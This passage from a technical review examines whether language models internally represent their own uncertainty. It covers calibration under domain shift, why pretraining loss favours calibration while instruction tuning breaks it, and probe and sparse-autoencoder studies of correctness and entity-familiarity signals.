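where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and the ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Take a value of s that is three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. At 21% accuracy the starting odds are 0.21/0.79 = 0.27. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.80, which is a probability of 44%, and the readout learns to report 44% for this value. At 65% accuracy the starting odds are 1.86, and multiplying by 3 gives 5.57, or 85%. The model now reports 44% for answers that are right 85% of the time.

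| Likelihood ratio of s | Confidence learned at 21% accuracy | True chance of being right at 65% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8% | 38% |
| 1 | 21% | 65% |
| 3 | 44% | 85% |
| 10 | 73% | 95% |

Better training on the source questions would not help. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on its source data, needs correcting when the class proportions change (in the paper's example, from 50–50 to 20–80).

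Average confidence rises on the easier questions because strong evidence is more common, but it rises far too little. If s has only two values, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, the average goes from 21% to 29%. At GPT-3's accuracies of about 26% and 57%, the same signal would have given an average confidence of only 32% on the multi-answer questions, well below the 41% or more that GPT-3 reached. So if GPT-3's confidence was based on evidence of this sort, either the evidence was stronger or something else, such as the type of question, indicated that the new questions were easier.

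This change breaks calibration but leaves AUROC the same, because AUROC depends only on how common each value of s is among right answers and among wrong ones, and that hasn't changed. When s is a probability, calibration holds but AUROC changes. In the example with values of 10% and 90%, AUROC moves from 0.79 to 0.88 while calibration stays perfect. A study that reports only a probe's AUROC on new questions therefore doesn't show whether a confidence based on that probe would be calibrated.

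A correlation between s and uncertainty is therefore not enough for calibration to carry over, and the abstract of the GPT-3 paper claims only such a correlation for the model's representations. In both cases above, s correlates with correctness on both sets of questions, but only the readout of a probability stays calibrated. Equal accuracy on the source and target doesn't guarantee calibration either. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an example where a score is 1/4 or 3/4 equally often and is perfectly calibrated on the source. On the target, answers scored 1/4 are right 75% of the time and those scored 3/4 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

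Real changes of subject need not fit either pattern. Afrin and Shihab had eight small language models judge the probability that another model's answers were right, in eight domains that included mathematics, coding and summarisation. In 34% of transfers from one domain to another, Platt scaling fitted on the first domain gave a higher squared error than leaving the scores unscaled. Adding a standard correction for a changed base rate raised that share to 49%.

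### The rival explanation

The main alternative is that GPT-3 had no measure of its own uncertainty, and that the training built a new predictor of difficulty from ordinary features of the questions. Such a predictor could still generalise to some extent by using what the model had learned in pretraining about which types of question are easy. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) relies on a similar idea. It trains a separate model to infer from a few unlabelled questions roughly what kind they are, and to adjust a language model's confidences accordingly.

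The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Training teaches the model to report an existing signal | Training builds a new difficulty predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Tens may be enough, since only the readout is new | Enough to cover many kinds of question |
| Where stated confidence transfers | To the same questions as a probe for correctness | To questions that resemble the training questions |
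| A few labelled answers from the new domain | Repair calibration if the ranking is intact | Often fail, because the ranking is wrong too |
| Training on another model's record | Works less well than training on the model's own | Works about as well, if the same questions are hard for both |

Success with few examples, such as the fifty given to GPT-3, is the weakest of these tests, because a model could learn to link existing difficulty features to a confidence level from just as few. The comparison with probes is a stronger test, and GPT-3's results on the multi-answer questions don't fit it well.

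Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found signs of both processes. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how much probability they would put on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They then compared the trained confidence with two quantities, the model's actual accuracy and its output consistency, which is

1 − H / log M

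where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and 0 if it spreads it evenly.

Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy on medical topics left out of training. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, it correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across the ten models, the confidence of those trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when they were tested on science or medicine. The models' confidence also began to follow consistency early in training. It came to reflect their errors accurately only later, and this did not extend far beyond questions like those in training.

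The early, widely shared part of this fits the hypothesis, since a model's consistency exists before any confidence training. The later part looks like the rival's difficulty predictor. But the signal that travels has a serious flaw. A model can choose the same wrong answer every time, and on the medical questions the trained confidence was high for many answers that were almost certain to be wrong. In terms of the derivation, P(correct | s) depends on how many such confident errors a domain contains, so a readout of consistency can keep a good ranking and still lose its calibration. (Yax and colleagues compared correlations, which do not measure calibration.)

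Kim and Moon fine-tuned three vision-language models to predict their own accuracy on whole kinds of task, and tested them on kinds left out of training. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points on average, and afterwards they were within about 2. When models were trained on a different model's record of accuracy, their predictions moved towards that model's accuracy instead. But when asked which of two new kinds of task they would do better on, the models trained on their own record chose correctly 48–68% of the time, and those trained on another model's record did so 52–63% of the time. The models seem to have learned a typical level of accuracy but little about their particular weaknesses.

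This counts against the hypothesis, but perhaps only weakly, because the models had to predict their accuracy before attempting any question, and a signal might appear only once a model starts to answer. Kim and Moon found some evidence of this. The average probability a model assigned to its own answers, measured on only five questions of each kind, did correlate with its particular strengths and weaknesses, at 0.26 after allowing for the accuracy of other models.

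The repair test depends on what is wrong with a confidence. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split squared error into three parts:

squared error = outcome noise + information the score lacks + mapping error

Remapping the score can remove only the mapping error. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of the answers are right, changing the confidence to 0.8 makes the model perfectly calibrated but lowers its mean squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16.

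If s is evidence whose meaning has stayed the same, all the error from the change of domain is mapping error, and one number can correct it. Going from 21% to 65% accuracy multiplies the correct odds by 7 at every value of s, which adds 1.94 to the log odds. Sixteen labelled answers would estimate an accuracy of 65% with a standard error of 12 points, which is rough but much better than the 44-point error of keeping the 21% estimate. The adjustment does not correct errors in the original readout because, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes, an error in the log odds stays the same size after it.

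When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on sixteen labels from the new domain, it increased the squared error in 12% of transfers, compared with 34% when they fitted it on the old domain. With temperature scaling, which adjusts one number instead of two, the figures were 9% and 13%. So a few labels help, at least for models judging answers that aren't their own, although much of the benefit depends on the method. Recalibrating this way would support the hypothesis only if it worked for a model's confidence in its own answers, on questions where a difficulty rule ranks them badly.

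A repair that uses no labels has to assume something about how the domains are related. Dey and colleagues, for example, fit the new mapping to a probe's predictions on unlabelled target questions, which works if the probe's errors average to zero at each level of confidence. Afrin and Shihab prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Two domains can look identical without labels even though 25% of answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Any confidence assigned to both must then be off by at least 25 points in at least one of them.

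## How next-token training could produce an estimate of uncertainty

If a model's hidden states carry a measure of uncertainty before any confidence training, that measure must come from pretraining. But pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text, not on whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that base models are well calibrated once their answers are grouped by meaning, offer the most developed explanation. They argue that a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss by a simple change, and that the change is easy for any model that can predict its own answers.

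### Confidence in a meaning

Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues define a collapsing function B, which takes a question x and an answer z and returns a class, so that all three strings land in the same class. Adding up the probabilities of the strings in each class k gives

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all answers z with B(x, z) = k

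The semantic confidence is the probability of the largest class, k*. There are too many possible strings to add up their probabilities exactly, so the researchers estimated it by sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and taking the share in the largest class. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the estimated semantic confidence is 70%.

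A model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if

P(the correct class is k* | π(k* | x) = c) = c, for every c

This is ordinary calibration, applied only to the most probable class. Full calibration covers the probabilities of all the classes together. It is a much stronger property, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect base models to have it.

### The gain from correcting an error

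Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every string in the largest class by 0.643 and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of the largest class would fall from 0.70 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. The wordings within each class would keep their relative probabilities, and the model would need no new information about which answer is right.

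The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In the 60% of cases where the correct answer is in the largest class, its probability shrinks by a factor of 6/7, which adds 0.154 nats to the loss. In the other 40%, its probability grows by a factor of 4/3, which removes 0.288 nats. The average saving per question is

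0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 ≈ 0.023 nats

Theorem 7 in the paper turns this example into an equivalence. It considers every change that picks a multiplier for the largest class according to the model's confidence c. A model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no such change would lower its loss. To see why, write the multiplier as exp(ε·τ(c)), where τ is any function of the confidence and ε sets the size of the change. At ε = 0, the slope of the loss is

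average of τ(c) · (c − y)

where y is 1 if the largest class is correct and 0 otherwise. If this is zero for every choice of τ, then c must equal the accuracy at every level of confidence. The loss is also convex in ε, so if a small change doesn't help, a large one won't either.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler argument of the same kind. It takes all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and compares their total probability under the model with their total in the training text. The difference between the totals equals the slope of the loss when the whole group is rescaled, so it should be zero for a model at a minimum of the loss. This argument assumes less about training, but it also establishes less, because the difference would also be zero for a model that gave every string the same probability.

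The reduction in loss is small in either case. An inequality in Nakkiran and colleagues' appendix implies that it is at least twice the square of the calibration error. In the example, this minimum is 0.02 nats. If the model had been right 68% of the time instead of 60%, correcting its confidence would have reduced the loss by only about 0.001 nats, spread over all the tokens of the answer. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to correct large errors in confidence but puts very little pressure on slight ones.

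### Whether training leaves easy gains behind

Theorem 7 doesn't show that real models are calibrated. For that, two further steps have to hold, and the support for them is weaker.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| A model that can predict how its own answers will be distributed can easily make the correction | Proof of a weaker version (Theorem 10) |
| Pretraining leaves no easy correction unmade | Assumption, with proofs of related claims |
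| A model with no such correction left to make is calibrated | Full proof (Theorem 7) |

The assumption about pretraining comes from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues. It is fairly modest, since it requires only that no simple change would improve the model, not that the model is the best possible one. In 2024 they proved a related result: if small networks can represent a set of changes, then none of those changes can improve the lowest-loss network in a somewhat larger family by more than a tiny amount. In practice, models are trained by gradient descent, which may not find that network.

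Nakkiran and colleagues also note that developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training while the loss gets worse because they care more about the error rate. This could explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a stronger theorem for recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a working memory from one token to the next. The theorem concerns tests that use k tokens at a time to distinguish a model's text from real text. If a test succeeds by a margin α, using it to reweight the model's output can reduce the loss by at least α²/4k per token. So a model whose loss barely improves when it is made slightly larger must pass every test up to a certain size.

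Miscalibration would make such a test possible. In the example above, the largest class holds 70% of the model's answers but only 60% of the correct ones. However, a small network would have to be able to run the test, which requires recognising the questions on which the model is 70% confident. Cao and Vempala also assume that training finds the lowest loss available at each size, and the running time in their guarantee grows exponentially with k. The theorem makes the earlier assumption more believable but does not establish it for today's language models.

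Pretraining leaves models miscalibrated over long passages. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models with up to about 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and code for up to 1,024 tokens. If a model's uncertainty were right on average, the entropy of its own text would equal its loss on human text. Instead the entropy was too high, and the gap widened as the text got longer, because an unlikely token early on can derail what follows. Larger models were hardly better on articles and stories. At the rate of improvement Cao et al. describe as typical for text, cutting the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

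This limits the assumption more than it refutes it, because nobody knows an easy correction for long texts. One correction would require adding up probabilities over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that a more tractable, though still impractical, correction exists if one can train predictors of how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each candidate token. This closely resembles Nakkiran and colleagues' requirement for short answers, where a model must also predict its own output.

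### Why the correction requires self-prediction

A language model chooses tokens, not whole answers. To make answers meaning "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust the probability of the first token, when it has not yet settled on a wording. Theorem 10 gives the rule:

new p(token) ∝ old p(token) × [1 + (m − 1) · g]

Here m is the multiplier for the model's level of confidence (0.643 in the example), and g is the chance that the answer ends up in the largest class if the model chooses this token.

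Suppose the model starts its answer with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's" 30% of the time and "Rome" 20% of the time. If two-thirds of the answers beginning with "It's" go on to name Paris, the model's semantic confidence in Paris is 50% + 20% = 70%.

| First token | Old probability | g | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.43 |
| It's | 0.30 | 2/3 | 0.762 | 0.30 |
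| Rome | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The same rule applies to the token after "It's", and the total probability for Paris is 60%. To apply the rule, the model needs its overall confidence before the first token, to choose m, and then needs g at every step. Theorem 10 shows that if these quantities are available, a small circuit added to the model can apply the rule. It doesn't show that training would produce that circuit, so it only partly supports this step of the argument.

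The theory requires the model to form an internal estimate of uncertainty by estimating how its own answers will be distributed. It can do this without knowing which answer is correct.

### Tests on base models

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they can predict their likely answer from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: school word problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and facts chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

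Nearly all the base models were well calibrated whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence, which is good evidence that the calibration concerns the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. Size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the questions it can't answer. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the effect of size may depend on how one measures confidence.

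### How post-training breaks calibration

The link between loss and calibration depends on the logarithmic loss used in pretraining. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, and later stages of this often use other objectives. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model might get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If its favourite answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer with probability q earns an average reward of at most

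0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy is always to give the favourite answer, which raises semantic confidence to 100% while accuracy stays at 60%. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that most tests developers use to judge their models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always scores at least as well.

Many of the instruction-tuned models in the experiments were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. To look for the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B model with two fine-tuned versions. The first had supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which keeps the logarithmic loss. The second had the same supervised training followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better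 calibrated.

This result matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from only one family of models, and the DPO stage also changed the training data. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is a broader claim than this comparison supports.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide more evidence in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and computed confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. They also separated the effects of tuning and the chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The table gives the ECE of each version.

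| Model | Base | Tuned, plain format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the ECE by 13 points on average, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. Tuning alone also improved accuracy by about 4 points, so the higher ECE wasn't simply due to worse answers. The increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma. Presumably the details of the tuning matter, and a theory that only distinguishes logarithmic loss from other objectives can't predict their effects.

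The base model remains calibrated, and *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to recalibrate the tuned model without labelled answers. The method fits a single temperature to the tuned model's probabilities by comparing them with the base model's. It gives full weight to questions on which the two models agree and varying weight to the rest. Because the information about calibration comes from a separate model, this isn't evidence that the tuned model still carries a calibrated estimate.

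### Chain of thought and the adapter test

Chain of thought should break calibration for a different reason. When a model has to work through a problem, it usually can't predict its answer from the question alone. The base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on the mathematics datasets, where they were underconfident. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled chains of reasoning reached a different one. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer, the model gets the question right with a semantic confidence of only 60%. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems. The theory predicts that calibration may fail in these cases, but not in which direction.

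Nakkiran and colleagues also tested self-prediction directly. They added a small adapter to a frozen base model (a set of extra weights, trained by a method called LoRA) and trained it to give, straight after the question, the final answers that the original model would produce. For the chain-of-thought versions, the adapter had to skip the reasoning. The targets were 50 sampled answers to each GSM8K question, right or wrong, with 2,000 questions held back for testing. The score was

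gap = adapter's loss on the model's answers − entropy of those answers

which is zero if the adapter predicts the distribution perfectly.

Testing five sizes of Qwen2.5 with three answer styles gave 15 results. The original model was well calibrated where the gap was small. Both the gap and the calibration error were large in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model answering in sentences. It is impressive that the test can predict calibration at all without using the correct answers. But all 15 results come from one model family and one dataset, and five involve chain of thought, so much of the correlation could come from any difference between reasoning and answering directly.

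A model can sometimes predict the answer it will give after reasoning. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and asked it to predict, without reasoning, which it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its later choices than the answers it gave without reasoning were. But a choice between two options is much easier to predict than the result of a long calculation, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation of the mathematics results.

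### What this gives the GPT-3 hypothesis

The theory gives a reason why pretraining might create an estimate of uncertainty, because a model that can predict its own answers can use the prediction to lower its loss, but it doesn't prove that the estimate exists. Theorem 10 assumes that a model can already predict its answers and concludes that correcting its confidence is easy. Nobody has proved the converse, and a model could in principle be calibrated just because its token probabilities match the text well, without computing its overall confidence anywhere. The success of the adapter test shows that a model can easily learn to predict its answers. But because the adapter changed weights throughout the network, the test doesn't show that the frozen model already contains the prediction, let alone that a linear probe could find it along a single direction.

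A semantic confidence of 70% went with roughly 70% accuracy on both trivia and mathematics, which suggests that the signal means the same thing for both kinds of question. If a model's hidden states encode semantic confidence, and encode it the same way for both, a readout learned on trivia should stay calibrated on mathematics.

However, all four datasets resemble material in the pretraining data. The theory implies calibration only on the model's training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for questions unlike anything in that data. It requires the model to fit each kind of question separately, which the model can do only if it recognises which kind it is facing. The researchers also expect failures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model may have learned the popular error with high confidence.

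An estimate of how far GPT-3's answers will agree also wouldn't by itself explain why its stated confidence rose on multi-answer questions. When any prime below 208 is correct, grouping by meaning still leaves each prime as a separate answer, so semantic confidence stays low. The theory allows any grouping, so one could choose a B that puts all the valid primes in one class. But the model would then have to predict whether its answer will be valid, which is much closer to knowing that it is right.

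Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the six base models to state a percentage for each option on MMLU. The ECE of those stated percentages averaged 0.39, compared with 0.06 for the option probabilities. The comparison somewhat favours the probabilities, because they have to add up to 1 across the four options. The result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' view of GPT-3 before its confidence training.

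Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* that later models, including reasoning models, also struggle to describe in words the range of answers they might give and how likely each is. The models could do it if they first sampled a set of answers and then summarised them. This doesn't require an internal estimate of uncertainty, because the model can read its own answers.

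## Predicting from hidden states whether an answer will be correct

The theory of pretraining makes it plausible that a model internally estimates its own uncertainty, but only experiments can show whether its hidden states contain such an estimate. An early set of experiments dates from 2022, the same year as the GPT-3 work.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four base models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They asked whether a model can judge an answer it has already given, and whether it can predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly.

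The model samples an answer, then gets a new prompt with the question, that answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability it assigns to (A), and computing it needs no training. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to lie near 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, as one would expect if the models could already rank their answers and the examples only showed them which probabilities to assign. This may also explain why GPT-3 improved with fifty examples in its prompt.

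P(True) also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt listed five of the model's own samples. This is weaker evidence of an internal estimate, because the model can read in the prompt how much its samples agree.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", comes before any answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a value head, an extra output that turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into one number. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA. If k of the 30 were right, the training set contained k copies of the question with the label "I know" and 30 − k copies with the label "I don't know". The cross-entropy over those copies is lowest when the output is k/30, so the head learns to predict the model's success rate on the question. (Success isn't quite knowledge. Owain Evans, one of the GPT-3 paper's authors, pointed out that a model asked for a composite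 number up to 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking integers at random.)

The larger models' P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. The table gives the largest model's results, first with training on TriviaQA alone and then with training on the first four tasks listed. GSM8K was new to the model in both cases.

| Test questions | TriviaQA training: AUROC | TriviaQA training: Brier | Four-task training: AUROC | Four-task training: Brier |
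|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

When the models were trained only on trivia, discrimination partly carried over to the other tasks and improved with model size. Calibration was often poor, usually because the models were underconfident. On Lambada, P(IK) was uniformly low, and the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, yet its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times as high as when training included arithmetic. Most of the ranking information was available, so much of the error probably came from assigning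 the wrong probabilities.

P(IK) also changed when the prompt included extra information, although the training questions came without any. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Hints for word problems also raised P(IK), while hints from other problems lowered it. A fixed rule about which trivia topics are hard would not produce these changes.

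Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model along with the value head, so the training could have created new features as well as learned to read existing ones. This makes their results less direct evidence about what the pretrained model's hidden states represent. They also acknowledged that the head might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether the model itself can answer it.

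### A direction trained on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the first problem by freezing the model and using the correctness direction described earlier, a difference of means taken before the model answers. In six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained the direction on TriviaQA and applied it to five other question sets. Three covered facts: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The other two were simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

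They compared the direction with two other methods. In one, the model stated a percentage confidence before answering. In the other, a logistic regression predicted the model's success from a text embedding of the question, produced by a separate OpenAI model. This predictor therefore used the content of the question but no information from inside the model answering it. The table gives the AUROC of each method for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

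| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text-embedding predictor | Verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

For the other five models, logistic regression on the embeddings was better than the direction on TriviaQA (0.85 against 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, for example). A more flexible predictor, built from decision trees on the same embeddings, beat the direction on TriviaQA for all six models. But on the three other factual sets and arithmetic, the direction beat the logistic regression in 23 of 24 comparisons, so the hidden states carried information that was more widely useful. Presumably the logistic regression had learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, which helped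 little with birth years or subtraction.

However, part of the direction's advantage could come from its simplicity. A difference of means is much less able to overfit the training questions than a logistic regression with 3,072 weights. Also fitting a difference of means to the embeddings would have separated the effect of the method from that of the hidden states.

Verbalised confidence often barely predicted correctness. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.50, the level of chance, on all four factual sets. But for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, it reached 0.91, above the direction's 0.84. The paper describes the direction as the best method on arithmetic, which is therefore not true for its largest model.

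On GSM8K, the direction's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took this as a failure to generalise to mathematical reasoning. But the models had to give the final number immediately, without written working, and were right only 11% to 44% of the time. The result is therefore more about predicting whether mental arithmetic will succeed than about reasoning. A direction trained on GSM8K did separate right from wrong answers to some extent, so the low AUROC was at least partly due to poor transfer.

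Finding the direction took little data. A direction found from 160 TriviaQA questions worked fairly well, and one found from 2,560 matched the result from all 48,540. Larger models needed fewer examples. Like GPT-3's success with fifty examples, this is consistent with the hypothesis that pretrained models represent their own uncertainty, but it doesn't establish what the signal is.

### A ranking that needs a new threshold

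AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, not how well a particular threshold separates right answers from wrong ones. In an appendix to the same paper, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a threshold chosen on TriviaQA to turn the score into a prediction of right or wrong. For Ministral 8B on the cities questions, the prediction had an accuracy of 0.500, although the AUROC was 0.840. The accuracy figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, in which case 0.500 is no better than guessing. With an AUROC of 0.84, some threshold must give an accuracy of at least 0.71 on that measure, so the score still ranked answers well on the new subject, but the TriviaQA threshold was wrong for it. Llama 3.3 70B had the same problem on arithmetic, with an accuracy of 0.520 and an AUROC of 0.835.

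A model that learned to report this signal on trivia could therefore still give badly calibrated confidences about cities.

### Answers of "I don't know"

Some of the models answered "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. These questions scored lower on the correctness direction than those the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures confidence, and that a model declines to answer only when its confidence is very low.

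This finding is partly circular, because the researchers counted "I don't know" answers as wrong when they computed the direction, which pulls the direction towards those answers. The finding is still informative, because counting them as wrong doesn't guarantee that they will lie beyond the other wrong answers.

The direction might partly measure whether the model recognises a name, since some of the highest scores went to questions about famous people. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late.

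### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal features of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of many fixed directions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

For any one input, nearly all the activations a are zero. Each direction d is a feature, and researchers can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

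Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma about films, cities, songs and basketball players. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on the names of one group than on those of the other. They did this separately for each of the four types of entity, ranked the features by their lowest result, and picked the top ones. One of these is active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan".

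The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues intervened on the instruction-tuned version, which sometimes declines to answer. Adding the unknown-entity feature to the hidden states made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-entity direction.

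Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism for the effect. Certain attention heads, components that move information between tokens, normally retrieve facts from the position of the name. Adding the unknown-entity feature made them attend to the name less. Adding the features changed reported uncertainty only slightly, as measured by the balance between "yes" and "no" when they asked the model "Are you sure you know" a given film or player.

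This looks very like what Lin and colleagues proposed for GPT-3, that pretraining creates a representation and later training makes the model act on it. In a 2025 article on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers described a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for being unable to answer were active by default, and features for familiar entities suppressed them. But the researchers doubted that this was self-knowledge in a deeper sense, because the model might just be using a name's familiarity to predict whether it can answer. In one case, it recognised an author's name and then made up a paper by that author.

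### Switching a feature on is not enough

Adding a vector large enough to change a model's behaviour may push its hidden states far outside their normal range. Ferrando and colleagues added one roughly twice as long as the hidden state. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated this on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and got the same strong effect. They then tried values that the unknown-entity feature takes on ordinary questions, which barely changed how often the model declined to answer.

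Their main test pairs a question about a known entity with a matching one about an unknown entity, and copies the feature's value from one to the other. If the feature fully explains why the model declines more often on unknown entities, copying its value into the known-entity question should reproduce the whole difference:

sufficiency = change in the rate of declining after copying / natural difference in the rate

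A score of 1 means that the copied value transfers the whole difference. For both published features, it transferred only a small part. The test can detect such effects, since a separate refusal direction did change behaviour at natural values.

Che and Li also tested the difference of means between known and unknown entities, the same kind of direction as in the correctness experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the unknown-entity value alone produced much of the declining to answer, but copying in the known-entity value did little to stop it, possibly because Llama carries the same information elsewhere. Gemma showed roughly the reverse.

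This doesn't completely undermine the earlier finding that blocking the direction reduced refusals. Ferrando and colleagues blocked it at every layer and every token, which disturbs more than the value at one name. Together, the results are good evidence that these models represent familiarity, but much weaker evidence that any single feature controls whether they decline to answer.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) shows even more clearly that a direction can detect a property without controlling the related behaviour. A linear probe separated real from made-up entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards (AUROC 1.000). Steering along the probe's direction barely changed the model's behaviour, and the small effect it had was to make fabrication worse. In four models, that direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.20 with the direction that did produce refusals.

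### Where in the network the signal appears

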